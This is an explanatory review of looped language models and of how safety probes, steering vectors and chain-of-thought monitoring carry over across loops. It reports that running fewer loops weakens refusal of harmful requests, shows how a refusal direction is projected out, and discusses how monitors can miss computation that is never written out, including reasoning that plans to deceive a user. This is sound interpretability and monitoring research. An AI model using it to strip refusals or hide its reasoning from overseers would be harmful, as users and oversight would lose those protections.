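# Probes and activation steering in language models that reuse their layers a variable number of times

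## Looped models, probes and steering vectors

A looped language model, also called a recurrent-depth model, applies one block of layers several times, with the same weights each time, before it predicts the next piece of text. In most language models every layer runs once per prediction, so the number of layers fixes the amount of computation. Whoever runs a looped model can vary that amount by choosing how many times the block repeats, such as two, four or thirty-two, without changing the weights. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Most current research on looped models uses two model families, Huginn and Ouro, both from 2025.

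Several tools of AI safety research read or change what happens inside a model between the prompt and the answer. A linear probe reads a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the model's internal numbers. A steering vector changes those numbers to change the model's behaviour. Researchers built these tools on models that run their layers once. Whether the tools also work on looped models, which reuse their layers a variable number of times, has become a practical question. One reason is an unconfirmed press report, discussed by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping. Another is the finding in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) that open looped models refuse fewer harmful requests when they run fewer loops.

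### How a loop works

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. Both parts add their results to the vector. After the last layer, an output head converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The vector at any point on this path is the model's state for that token, which interpretability papers often call the hidden state or the residual stream.

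A looped model sends the state through the same layers again. Azizi and colleagues write the update as

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, r-1$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f$ is the shared block (the layers that the model reuses), $h_k$ is the state after $k$ loops (passes through the shared block), and $r$ is the total number of loops. The output head turns $h_r$ into a prediction. Since $f is the same in every loop, a smaller $r$ only means that the head is applied to an earlier state.

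*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) converts a small conventional model into a looped one and trains it to follow chains of names. In one puzzle, Ben passes to Max, Max to Eve, and Eve to Kai, and the model must say who comes three steps after Ben. At the last token of the question, $h_0$ holds an encoding of the prompt. The state should encode Max after one loop, Eve after two, and Kai after three. If an operator stops the model after two loops, it answers "Eve", which is fluent but wrong. A fourth loop can move the state past the right answer.

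Shapiro obtained this regular schedule by training the model to give the correct name after every loop. Without that supervision, a model may divide the work among its loops differently. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained small looped models to follow eight links in a graph, with only the destination as the target, and decoded the state after each loop. The model with eight loops advanced about one link per loop on some inputs and about two on others. A model with six loops advanced at irregular speeds. Every loop uses the same weights, but what they compute depends on the state the loop receives.

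### Huginn and Ouro

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model. Two entry layers run once and turn the prompt into an encoding $e$. A shared block of four layers then runs in a loop, updating a state that starts as random numbers. Each loop takes the previous state and $e$ as input. Two exit layers run once on the final state. During training, the number of loops was drawn at random with an average of 32; most draws were below the average and a few were far above it. At 32 loops the computation is $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers deep, although the model stores only eight layers.

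Ouro, introduced by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, has a simpler design that repeats an entire ordinary stack of layers. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter model has 48, and both run all their layers four times. Training began with eight loops, but the loss spiked, so the researchers switched to four after the first three trillion of 7.7 trillion tokens. Each size comes in a base version and a "Thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning before answering. The Thinking version was trained further on about 8.3 million examples, mostly mathematics and code.

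The table gives the specifications that matter for probing. An execution step is one layer in one loop, and its physical layer is the layer whose weights it uses.

| | Huginn-0125 | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that run once | 2 entry, 2 exit | none | none |
| Physical layers in the shared block | 4 | 24 | 48 |
| Loops in training | 32 on average, random | 4 | 4 |
| Execution steps in the shared block | 128 at 32 loops | 96 | 192 |
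| Numbers in one token's state | 5,280 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Starting state | random | embedded prompt | embedded prompt |
| Prompt in later loops | supplied again each time | only inside the state | only inside the state |
| Training loss | after the last loop | after every loop | after every loop |
| Exit gate | no | yes | yes |

A model's full depth is the number of loops it was trained with or is normally run with, which is four for Ouro and about 32 for Huginn. Running fewer or more loops than this lowers accuracy. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Zhu and colleagues report that the base Ouro-1.4B scores 41% with one loop, 67% with four and 64% with eight. Huginn solves essentially none of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K with one loop, and about 42% with 32 loops under the more lenient of two scoring rules.

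The table's row on the prompt describes a design choice called input injection. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest form for small models, adding the original token embeddings back to the state in each loop before the shared block runs. Huginn instead concatenates $e$ and the state and passes the result through a learned matrix. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent on a function that depends on data, where each step needs the data again and a procedure given the data only at the start would end somewhere that depended on where it began. Ouro has no injection, so its update is $h_{k+1} = f(h_k)$, with the embedded prompt as $h_0$.

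Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, call the Ouro design a carry loop and the Huginn design a re-read loop. Among other recent models, they classify LoopUS as a carry loop and Parcae and Rec-OLMo as re-read loops. The difference matters for any experiment that edits the state, because damaging the initial state in a carry loop damages the prompt itself, while a re-read loop gives the next pass a clean copy of the prompt.

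### Stopping early

The simplest way to save computation is to fix a lower loop count for every token. A model can also stop at different points for different tokens. Ouro does this with an exit gate, a small learned part that takes the state $h_t$ at the end of loop $t$ and outputs a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there, given that the model has not stopped before. The probability of having stopped by loop $n$ is

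$$\mathrm{CDF}(n) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{n} (1 - \lambda_j)$$

for every loop before the last, and 1 at the last. The operator sets a threshold $q$, and the model stops at the first loop where this value reaches $q$. Suppose the gate outputs 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 on the first three loops. The cumulative values are then 0.10, 0.55 and 0.82. With $q = 0.5$ the model stops after loop 2, with $q = 0.8$ after loop 3, and with $q = 0.9$ it runs all four.

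Zhu and colleagues first trained the gate together with the language model, using a penalty that kept it from always choosing the last loop. They then froze the language model and trained the gate alone to continue as long as the latest loop had lowered the prediction loss by more than about 0.005. Huginn needs no trained gate because it stops once the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output probabilities of successive loops falls below 0.0005. Under this rule, Huginn took on average 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

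Azizi and colleagues checked that Ouro performs the same computation up to a given loop whether a fixed count or the gate stops it there. A probe for loop 2 therefore receives the same kind of state either way. According to Raschka, the released Ouro code runs all the loops and only afterwards picks which one supplies the output, so its gate saves no computation, and the states of the later loops exist even for tokens that "exited" early.

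Training partly determines how much a model depends on one loop count. Kuo and colleagues found that, on binary addition, models trained with a deterministic loop count were often accurate only in a narrow range of counts. Varying the count at random during training widened that range.

### Loops and written tokens

Looping adds depth to the computation for each token, but information still moves between tokens through attention. Within each loop, attention works as it does in an ordinary transformer, where the layer looks up vectors stored for earlier positions in the key-value cache. In the standard design, each loop has its own cache, so loop 2 at the current token looks up what loop 2 computed at earlier tokens. The formal definition in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) rules out reading another loop's cache, so at a single position the state is the only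 link from one loop to the next.

Systems that save memory break the strict rule. While generating text, Ouro can keep only the last loop's cache with almost no loss of accuracy on GSM8K (78.85%, against 78.92% with every loop's cache), whereas keeping only the first loop's cache reduces accuracy to 18.73%. Even when the score barely changes, the hidden states may still change, because with the last loop's cache, loop 1 at a new token reads vectors that loop 4 produced. A probe trained under the standard design would then be applied to states computed from different inputs.

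Each token the model chooses becomes part of the input for the next position, where Huginn starts the state from random numbers again. Huginn can instead start from the previous token's final state, which saves one or two loops per token. The loops' results can reach later positions through the cached vectors or the written token. A looped model can therefore write a chain of thought, a sequence of intermediate steps in ordinary text, like any other model, and Ouro-Thinking does so. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that Huginn scored much higher on GSM8K when it wrote its steps out than when the prompt suppressed them and left the work to the loops.

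### Tools for reading the state

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property from the state. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) defines it in one line as a linear map from hidden states to labels. To build one, a researcher collects prompts with known labels, say harmful and harmless, records the state $h$ for each, and looks for a vector $w$ such that the score $w \cdot h$ is high for one class and low for the other. A logistic probe fits $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

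$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

comes as close as possible to the labels. A difference-of-means probe skips the fitting: $w$ is the average state of the harmful prompts minus the average state of the harmless ones. Fitting usually separates the training examples better, and can also latch on to accidents of the training set.

The usual measure of a probe is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), a single-author preprint on Ouro, explains it as the chance that the probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports an AUC of 1.00 for a harm probe on the non-looped model Llama-3.1-8B. The AUC depends only on how the scores rank, so even a good AUC does not provide the threshold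 that a working monitor needs to decide when to raise an alarm.

Probe results are easy to inflate. Kirin reports that earlier versions of the same work put answers to the same question in both the training and test data, which made the probes look better than they were. *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of small looped transformers, describes a similar overlap in an earlier protocol. It also reports that the same probes on an untrained looped model stayed within 0.008 of chance accuracy, so the signal came from training. Even a probe result without these problems shows only that information is present in the state, not whether the model uses it.

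The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output head to an intermediate state and lists the tokens the head would predict from it. In an ordinary model the result is approximate, because the head was trained to decode only the last layer's output. Olszowiec and colleagues point out that the lens suits looped models better, because every loop ends at the point in the network where the head (or, in Huginn, the exit layers) is normally applied. Ouro's head was even trained on the state after every loop. In the middle of a loop, the lens is as approximate as in an ordinary model.

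### Tools for changing the state

A steering vector is a vector added to the state to change what the model does:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice of $v$ is again a difference of means. Azizi and colleagues take the average state over prompts the model refused and subtract the average over prompts it complied with. The result, $u$, is the refusal direction. Adding it should make refusal more likely. To test whether the model needs it, they take it out by projection:

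$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u}$$

where $\hat{u}$ is $u$ scaled to length one. The term $h \cdot \hat{u}$ measures how far the state extends along the refusal direction, and subtracting that much of $\hat{u}$ leaves a state with no component along it and everything at right angles unchanged. When they add $u$, they also try a random vector of the same length, since any large enough push may disturb a model.

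Even in an ordinary model, a direction that lets a probe read information accurately may not work well for steering. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered such a model along the probe's weights at layer 9, chosen because probes for all the paper's topics performed close to their best there. This changed the state at that layer, but the change faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering across a range of layers did affect the output.

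### Monitoring what a model writes

Chain-of-thought monitoring needs no access to the state. A person or a second model reads a model's written reasoning and looks for signs of trouble, such as a plan to deceive the user. Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a property of interest from that text. Monitoring can fail because the written reasoning misdescribes the computation behind it or leaves out the relevant step. Looping creates more opportunities for such omissions, since each extra loop adds computation before the next token without producing text.

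A looped model also leaves a state at the end of each loop, so per-loop monitoring could apply a probe or decoder to each of these states. Zhu and colleagues propose one form of this for Ouro. The model would draft text at an early loop, a safety check would screen the draft, and the model would then verify it with the full number of loops before the user saw any of it.

### Which layer 20?

In an ordinary model, "layer 20" refers to one place in the computation, so anyone with the same model can use a published probe for layer 20. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 physical layers four times, for a total of 192 execution steps, so layer 20 runs at steps 20, 68, 116 and 164. Its input has been through 19 layer executions on the first loop and 163 on the fourth. Kirin therefore always gives the loop along with the layer, as "layer ℓ at loop t".

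Changing the loop count complicates this numbering further. Step 96 is the middle of the computation at full depth but the end at two loops. At six loops, which Olszowiec and colleagues ran deliberately, there are 96 extra steps for which probes trained at full depth have no training data. The loop count also affects steering. Code attached to physical layer 20 runs whenever that layer runs, so unless it checks the loop number, it adds the steering vector four times at full depth and twice at two loops.

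A probe can be indexed in three ways under these conditions. A pooled probe belongs to one physical layer and is trained on the states from all of that layer's loops together, which gives 48 probes for Ouro-2.6B. It can run at any loop count, but it assumes that one $w$ and one $b$ suit every loop. If every harmful prompt outscores every harmless one within each loop, but all scores rise from loop to loop, the AUC within each loop is perfect. A single threshold can still fail, either by missing harmful prompts in loop 1 or by flagging harmless ones in loop 4.

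A per-step probe is fitted to one execution step, so Ouro-2.6B needs 192 of them to cover every step. These probes work even if the model represents a property differently in each loop, and they show the researcher at which step the property becomes readable. *Inside the Loop* fits one probe for each level of the computation and each hop of the puzzle. For some tests, Kirin joins the states of three layers on all four loops into one vector of 24,576 numbers. This vector can't be built if the model stops after two loops, and separate per-step probes fitted on four loops don't cover a fifth.

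A loop-conditioned probe sits between these. Each physical layer has one probe, which takes the loop number $k$ as an additional input. The simplest version would keep a single direction and give each loop its own offset, $w \cdot h + b_k$. A more flexible one would let the direction vary too, $(w + d_k) \cdot h + b_k$. There seems to be no published probe of this kind for a looped language model. The closest work conditions something other than a probe on the step. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) gives the loop number to the model itself, by adding a learned vector for each loop to the state before the shared block runs. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) mentions transcoders that take the time step as an input in diffusion models, and notes that nobody has extended that work to loops with shared weights. Transcoders are small networks that stand in for part of a model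 in a more readable form. A loop-conditioned probe would need training data from every loop it covers, unless $b_k$ and $d_k$ followed some rule that extended beyond the loops in the data.

The choice between the three depends on whether a property such as harmfulness lies along the same direction in the state from one loop to the next. If only the offset changes, a pooled probe needs only a separate threshold for each loop. If the direction changes, a pooled probe averages over different directions, and a steering vector taken from one loop may push the state the wrong way in another.

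## What sharing weights implies for a direction in the model's state

Using the same weights in every loop doesn't guarantee that a probe or steering vector made for one loop will work on the others, because each loop receives a different state, as Shapiro's name puzzle showed. Whether a direction keeps its meaning depends on how the state changes from loop to loop, and some of that can be worked out with simple algebra before running any safety experiments.

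### Moving a probe to another loop

Suppose a researcher fits a probe with direction $w$ and offset $b$ on loop $k$ and applies it on loop $m$. For any one prompt, the score changes by

$$(w \cdot h_m + b) - (w \cdot h_k + b) = w \cdot (h_m - h_k)$$

Only movement along $w$ counts. The state can travel a long way at right angles to $w$ without changing the score at all.

If the probe's score changes by the same amount for every prompt, moving the threshold repairs the probe. Suppose that on loop 2 harmful prompts score 3, harmless ones score 1, and the alarm threshold is 2. By loop 4 all scores have risen by 4, to 7 and 5. The old threshold now flags everything, but a threshold of 6 separates the two groups as well as before, and the AUC stays the same. The researcher doesn't need new labels, because the average rise over any set of prompts is the distance to move the threshold.

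A rotation of the relevant direction is a different problem. Let $d_k$ be the direction of a difference-of-means probe fitted on loop $k$. On loop $m$, the gap between its average scores for the two classes is

$$d_k \cdot d_m = \|d_k\| \, \|d_m\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. At 90 degrees the gap is zero, and no threshold helps. Beyond 90 degrees the harmless prompts score higher than the harmful ones. Smaller angles weaken the probe. As an illustration, assume that the scores in each class follow a bell curve and that the averages lie two standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.92. A rotation of 53 degrees shrinks the gap to 1.2 standard deviations and the AUC to 0.80. If the states spread equally in all directions, a new probe fitted on loop $m$ would get back to 0.92. For refusal directions in open looped models, researchers have measured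 how well the loops agree.

The formula gives the same angle whichever loop the probe comes from, so a pure rotation should hurt transfer in both directions. Kirin found that transfer was asymmetric in Ouro, using probes for whether an answer is correct. A probe trained on loop 1 scored 0.11 to 0.21 lower on loop 4 than a probe trained there. A probe trained on loop 4 did about as well on loop 1 as loop 1's own probe at two of the three layers tested, and slightly worse at layer 8. Probes from loops 2, 3 and 4 were interchangeable. Kirin's explanation is that all four loops share the direction but it is weak in the first, so a probe trained there gives a noisy estimate of it. Kirin also lists other possible causes, including changes of scale between loops and training the probes for only 60 steps.

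### Fixed points and repeating cycles

Probes for late loops should agree if the state converges to a fixed point, a state $h^*$ that the shared block returns unchanged, so $f(h^*, x) = h^*$. Between loops $k$ and $m$, a probe's score can change by at most $\|w\| \, \|h_m - h_k\|$, and $h_m - h_k$ is small when both states are near the fixed point. If every loop halves the distance to the fixed point, about a thousandth of the starting distance is left after ten loops, so probes for loops 10 and 30 would receive nearly the same state. Half the distance remains after loop 1, so the argument doesn't extend to early loops.

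Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, also examined the layers inside the shared block. If the state at the end of the block is the same after every loop, the first layer receives the same input each time and produces the same output, which is the second layer's input, and so on. Every layer therefore has its own fixed point. The state still changes from layer to layer, but it goes through the same cycle on every loop. In such a model, a single probe for one physical layer can be trained on states pooled from the late loops, but the next layer may still need a different direction.

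To find out which models settle, the researchers ran four of them for 128 loops on 256 problems from GSM8K. They measured how far each layer's state on each loop was from its state on loop 128.

| Model | Prompt in later loops | Normalisation of the state itself | Behaviour over 128 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | supplied again | within every layer | settles quickly |
| Llama 3.2 1B, converted to loops | supplied again | none | settles quickly |
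| Parcae 770M | supplied again | none | settles quickly |
| Ouro-1.4B | only inside the state | after every loop | keeps drifting |

The changes in Ouro's state from one loop to the next shrank, but the state never reached a fixed point. Small changes can add up to a large one, so comparing neighbouring loops is a weak test of whether a model has settled. Ouro's attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier token) stayed similar over eight loops and drifted later. A probe trained at four loops may therefore keep working for a few extra loops, but Ouro's design doesn't guarantee it.

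Geiping and colleagues noticed that Huginn also has exceptions, tokens whose states circle in an "orbit" or slide steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found this for only about 0.02% of tokens when they gave Huginn no system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a question). A long system prompt that described a persona raised the figure to 0.14%. At least one such token then appeared in 2.8% of the questions, which matters for a monitor that reads every token. The exact percentages depend on detection settings that the researchers chose by eye.

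Supplying the prompt again on every loop, called input injection, seems to be an important reason why a model settles. Blayney and colleagues built untrained 12-layer models with different arrangements of normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size. None was stable without input injection, and most were stable with it, although Ouro's arrangement remained unstable.

The Jacobian of a loop is a matrix that describes how a small change in the state entering the loop alters the state leaving it. Its spectral radius is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. This is roughly the factor by which the slowest-fading or fastest-growing small change is multiplied on each loop in the long run. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the standard result that a fixed point is stable when the spectral radius is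 below 1, and that smaller values make the state converge faster. The paper adds a training penalty to keep the spectral radius low.

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that when a loop receives the prompt only once (a carry loop), a spectral radius below 1 makes a fixed point easy to reach but independent of the input. With a spectral radius above 1, the model almost never reaches the fixed point. A carry loop that settled completely would end in the same state for harmful and harmless prompts, so a probe could not tell them apart. A re-read loop can have a different fixed point for every prompt.

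Blayney and colleagues also tested stability by itself. They trained 140-million-parameter versions of Parcae in which one number, $\rho$, multiplied the state carried from loop to loop. Training used eight loops on average and never more than 16. With $\rho = 0.25$, the model kept its internal pattern when run for up to 128 loops, but with $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing, the pattern drifted and predictions worsened beyond the trained range. A probe's reliability at untried loop counts may therefore depend on a design choice made before training.

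### Adding a steering vector once or on every loop

Steering raises the related question of what later loops do to a change in the state. Olszowiec and colleagues point out that a disturbance may fade or grow with each pass. For a small steering vector $v$, this can be written as

$$f(h + v, x) \approx f(h, x) + A v$$

where $A$ is the Jacobian. After $n$ further loops, the original change $v$ has become $A^n v$. If the operator adds $v$ after every one of $r$ loops, the total change at the end is

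$$v + A v + A^2 v + \dots + A^{r-1} v$$

Using one matrix for all the loops is an approximation, because the Jacobian depends on the state. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives this approximation some support. The paper fits linear maps, averaged over many inputs, that carry a state forward through the loops. When compared from each loop's own starting point, Huginn's maps are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991, while Ouro's have similarities between 0.81 and 0.99. Because the maps are averages, those for a single prompt may differ more.

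In the simplest case, the vector keeps its direction and each loop multiplies its length by $a$. The sum is then $(1 - a^r)/(1 - a)$ times the length of $v$, or $r$ times if $a$ is 1. The following figures are a worked example, not measurements from a model. They give the change along $v$ in units of the added vector's length.

| Factor per loop | Added after loop 1, read after loop 4 | Added after every loop, read after loop 2 | Added after every loop, read after loop 4 | Added after every loop, read after loop 32 |
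|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.512 | 1.8 | 2.95 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 1.1 | 1.331 | 2.1 | 4.64 | 201 |

With a factor of 0.8, a single early addition fades to about a thousandth of its size after 32 loops. Adding the vector on every loop makes the state settle at a new point, five times the vector's length from the old one. With a factor of 1.1, the change grows for as long as the model runs. After two loops of adding the vector each time, the two factors differ little, with total changes of 1.8 and 2.1 times the vector's length. We can therefore learn little about steering at a high loop count from an experiment at a low one.

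A published steering strength also applies only to the loop count it was tuned for. If an operator tunes the strength at four loops, with a factor of 0.8, and then runs the model with two, the total change falls from 2.95 to 1.8 unless the operator makes the vector about 1.6 times as long. Even then, the two-loop model may respond differently to the same change.

$A v$ rarely points exactly the same way as $v$. Suppose $v$ consists of equal parts along two directions, and each loop multiplies the first part by 0.9 and the second by 0.5. After three loops, the parts have shrunk to 0.73 and 0.125 of their original sizes, so the vector now points mostly along the first direction. If that direction has little to do with the intended behaviour, adding $v$ in an early loop can move the state a fair distance without producing the behaviour. Attention complicates this because a change to one token's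 state also affects the states of later tokens.

Unlike adding a direction, removing one has no cumulative effect, because projecting out the refusal direction again does nothing to a state that no longer contains it. The next loop can, however, write a new component along that direction, using information elsewhere in the state or, in a re-read loop, the prompt. One removal is enough only if the shared block doesn't write the component back.

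### How normalisation and nonlinearity limit the calculation

Transformers repeatedly normalise their vectors. A common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so that only its direction matters, apart from fixed learned weights. *DeepLoop* (2026) derives what happens when a model adds something to a state and then normalises the result. Write the state as $s u$, where $s$ is its scale and $u$ its direction, scaled to a root mean square of 1. For a vector $v$ that is small compared with the state,

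$$\mathrm{Norm}(s u + v) \approx u + \frac{v - \langle u, v \rangle u}{s}$$

where $\langle u, v \rangle$ is the dot product divided by the number of entries. The part of $v$ that points along the state disappears, and $s$ divides the rest. The same steering vector has a tenth of the effect on a state that is ten times as large.

Normalisation limits the effect of large changes. If a state of length 1 starts at right angles to $v$, and the additions build up as in the table with normalisation only at the end, a total of 2.95 gives a component of 0.95 along $v$ and 0.32 along the state's original direction. A total of 201 gives almost 1 and 0.005, so the steered component hardly grows while the original content almost disappears. A model that normalises after every loop, as Ouro does, would not build up a total of 201, but repeated steering can still displace information from the prompt.

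The linear approximation also fails when the model's response to steering is curved. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) examined steering vectors computed as differences of average states, looking for "sharp" directions, along which the response curves most strongly. These directions accounted for only 1–5% of the vector's squared length, yet steering along them alone reversed the intended behaviour on 53–100% of inputs. Removing them reduced the curvature along the vector, typically to about a quarter of its original value. If a loop amplified a sharp component more than the rest of the vector, a component that was small and harmless on the first loop could become large on a later one. There is no evidence yet on whether this happens in looped models.

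Neither approximation should use the matrices that Blayney and colleagues report for converted models (spectral radii between 0.45 and 0.52). Those matrices describe only how the model mixes the old state with the prompt before the shared block runs. The block's layers then change the state further, and the factor that matters for steering includes their effect.

### When training leaves the scale of the state free

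A steering vector's effect depends on the scale of the state, so it matters whether training controls that scale. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) shows why applying a loss after every loop may not control it. If the model normalises the state before the output head, multiplying the state by 10 leaves the prediction unchanged, so the loss does not directly penalise a large state. Inside the loop, each layer computes an update from a normalised copy of the state and adds that update to the unnormalised original. If the updates tend to point in the same direction as the state, the state grows on every loop.

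Sharma and Vu trained looped models of 44 and 129 million parameters on Wikipedia text, with four loops and no normalisation between them. The table shows the average length of the state after the fourth loop.

| Training | 44 million parameters | 129 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after the last loop, normalised output | 5,674 | 5,997 |
| Loss after every loop, normalised output | 39,207 | 56,051 |
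| Loss after every loop, output without normalisation | 44 | 77 |
| Loss after every loop, normalised output, penalty on state size | 17 | 22 |

In these models, a loss after every loop made the drift worse. A loss that depends on scale, or a direct penalty on the state's size, kept the drift small. *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports related growth in models with a loss only after the last loop, even though every layer used RMSNorm. Its six-layer model with 12 loops failed early in training. The paper suggests that a mild amplification on each loop accumulates, much as in the worked example above. It also reports unstable gradients, which may have contributed.

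The growth was very uneven across tokens. In one of Sharma and Vu's models, which had 44 million parameters, a normalised output and a loss after every loop, the median length was 2,986, the mean was 63,347, and one token in a hundred exceeded 340,000. A probe that takes the dot product of $w$ and the raw state would rank such tokens largely by length. For example, a token of length 100,000 with a cosine of only 0.1 to a unit-length $w$ scores 10,000, while a token of length 3,000 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 2,700. Normalising each state before applying the probe removes the effect of length, which a single new threshold can't do. It may lose little information, since the prediction loss rose by at most 0.0055 when Sharma and Vu reset every token's scale to its value after loop 1.

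A large scale can also make a model look as if it has settled. Sharma and Vu show that the change in the state's direction on each loop shrinks in proportion to $1/s$. In the 44-million-parameter model with uncontrolled scale, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5.58 after one loop and 5.59 after four. With the size penalty, perplexity improved from 5.22 to 5.00. Probes on the model with uncontrolled scale might agree well between loops only because the later loops hardly change the normalised state. Blayney and colleagues found the same effect in untrained models, where the state's direction seemed to converge only because its length kept growing. A test for fixed points should therefore measure length as well as direction.

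Ouro prevents runaway growth in the state's size by normalising the state after every loop. Sharma and Vu deliberately left this step out of their experiments and used much smaller models, so their results don't imply that Ouro has the problem. *Parcae* (2026) prevents runaway growth by limiting how strongly the injection step can amplify the state. Anyone working with a new looped model that has neither protection would need to check its state sizes before reusing a probe threshold or steering strength across loops.

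### Weight edits and state edits

An operator can steer a model by editing its weights instead of its state. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes a steered layer as

$$h_{i+1} = W h_i + b + m v$$

where $i$ counts layers, $W$ and $b$ are the layer's weights and bias, and $m$ is the strength. Adding $m v$ to the state has the same effect as adding it to the bias. In an ordinary model the layer runs once, so it makes no difference which of the two the operator chooses.

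In a looped model, all loops share the bias, so a change to it acts on every loop and accumulates like a vector added each time. Running more loops applies the change more times. An operator who edits the state instead can limit the edit to one loop, for example by adding a vector only after loop 3 or by applying a learned map that redirects one chosen loop.

Changing $W$ instead of $b$ makes the effect depend on the state. A change $\Delta W$ adds $\Delta W h_k$, which varies from loop to loop because $h_k$ does. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, makes many such changes. If developers fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests at four loops, the model also uses the new weights when it runs for two. Unless the training included a loss at two loops, nothing pushed the two-loop state towards a refusal.

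In Huginn-style models, an edit to an exit layer acts once, after the last loop, whereas an edit to an entry layer alters the encoding $e$ that every loop receives. In the Huginn-style models with input injection that Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained, the step before each loop is

$$\tilde{z}_t = \alpha \odot z_t + \delta \odot (W_{\mathrm{in}} e)$$

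Here $z_t$ is the state, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ is a learned matrix, and the entries of $\alpha$ lie between 0 and 1. An edit to $e$ therefore changes the state on every loop. A vector added once to $z_t$ is scaled down by $\alpha$ before the shared block runs, and the block may then restore it or shrink it further. In Ouro, an edit to the weights of any transformer layer affects every loop.

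## Probing and decoding studies of individual loops

Algebra can show how a probe trained on one loop might fail on another, but researchers have to measure what the state holds after a given loop. The clearest measurements come from small models trained on puzzles, because researchers know the correct result of every intermediate step and can look for it in the state. Huginn and Ouro are harder to study because nobody knows in advance which intermediate results they compute, if any.

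### An early study of regression

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, trained a one-layer looped transformer on numbers instead of text. Each prompt contained up to 40 examples of a hidden linear rule, with 20 input numbers and one output per example, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. The researchers then trained a separate probe for each loop to recover two quantities from the state. If $X$ is the matrix of example inputs and $y$ the list of outputs, the targets were

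$$X^\top y \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_{\mathrm{ols}} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$$

In the looped model, the probes recovered two quantities more accurately with every loop. One gives the direction of the first step of gradient descent from zero, and the other is the least-squares solution. In an ordinary 12-layer transformer, the probes were most accurate at about layer 10 and less accurate in later layers.

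These probes were two-layer neural networks, not linear probes, and such networks can learn a good deal by themselves. As a control, Yang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on prompts whose hidden rule had weights all equal to 1, so that it could learn only the statistics of the inputs, and tested it on random rules. The original probes had lower errors than this baseline, which suggests that they read something the model had computed from the examples.

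The study used a separate probe for each loop, as nearly all later studies have done. Its results show that the solution becomes easier to decode as the model loops, but not whether a probe trained on loop 5 would work on loop 15, or whether the solution lies along a fixed direction in the state.

### Following a walk hop by hop

*Inside the Loop* uses a puzzle in which every step has a known answer. The prompt lists, in shuffled order, the links of a single cycle through 16 numbered nodes, then gives a start node and a number of hops. A walk of four hops from node 3 might pass through 11, 6 and 2 and end at 9. The training loss came only from the output after the last loop, so the model's state after earlier loops had no training target of its own.

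The main looped model has four layers and runs them eight times. The researchers compared it with an ordinary model of 32 separate layers, which does the same amount of computation with eight times as many parameters. For every layer output and every hop, they fitted a linear classifier to the state at the last token before the answer. The classifier had to name the node that the walk reaches at that hop. They fitted it on 4,000 prompts and tested it on 1,000 others, and measured its selectivity,

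$$S = \mathrm{accuracy} - \mathrm{accuracy\ with\ shuffled\ labels}$$

where the second term comes from a classifier fitted after randomly reassigning the labels. Subtracting it removes whatever a probe can achieve without real information about the walk. A hop counts as decodable where $S$ is at least 0.5, and its onset is the first layer at which that happens.

The table lists the onsets for four-hop walks, as ranges over training runs that differed only in random seed. In the looped model, loop 2 ends at layer 8 and loop 4 ends at layer 16.

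| Model and learning rate | Runs | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 0.0003 | 3 | 7–8 | 10–13 | 12–20 | 16–24 | 100% |
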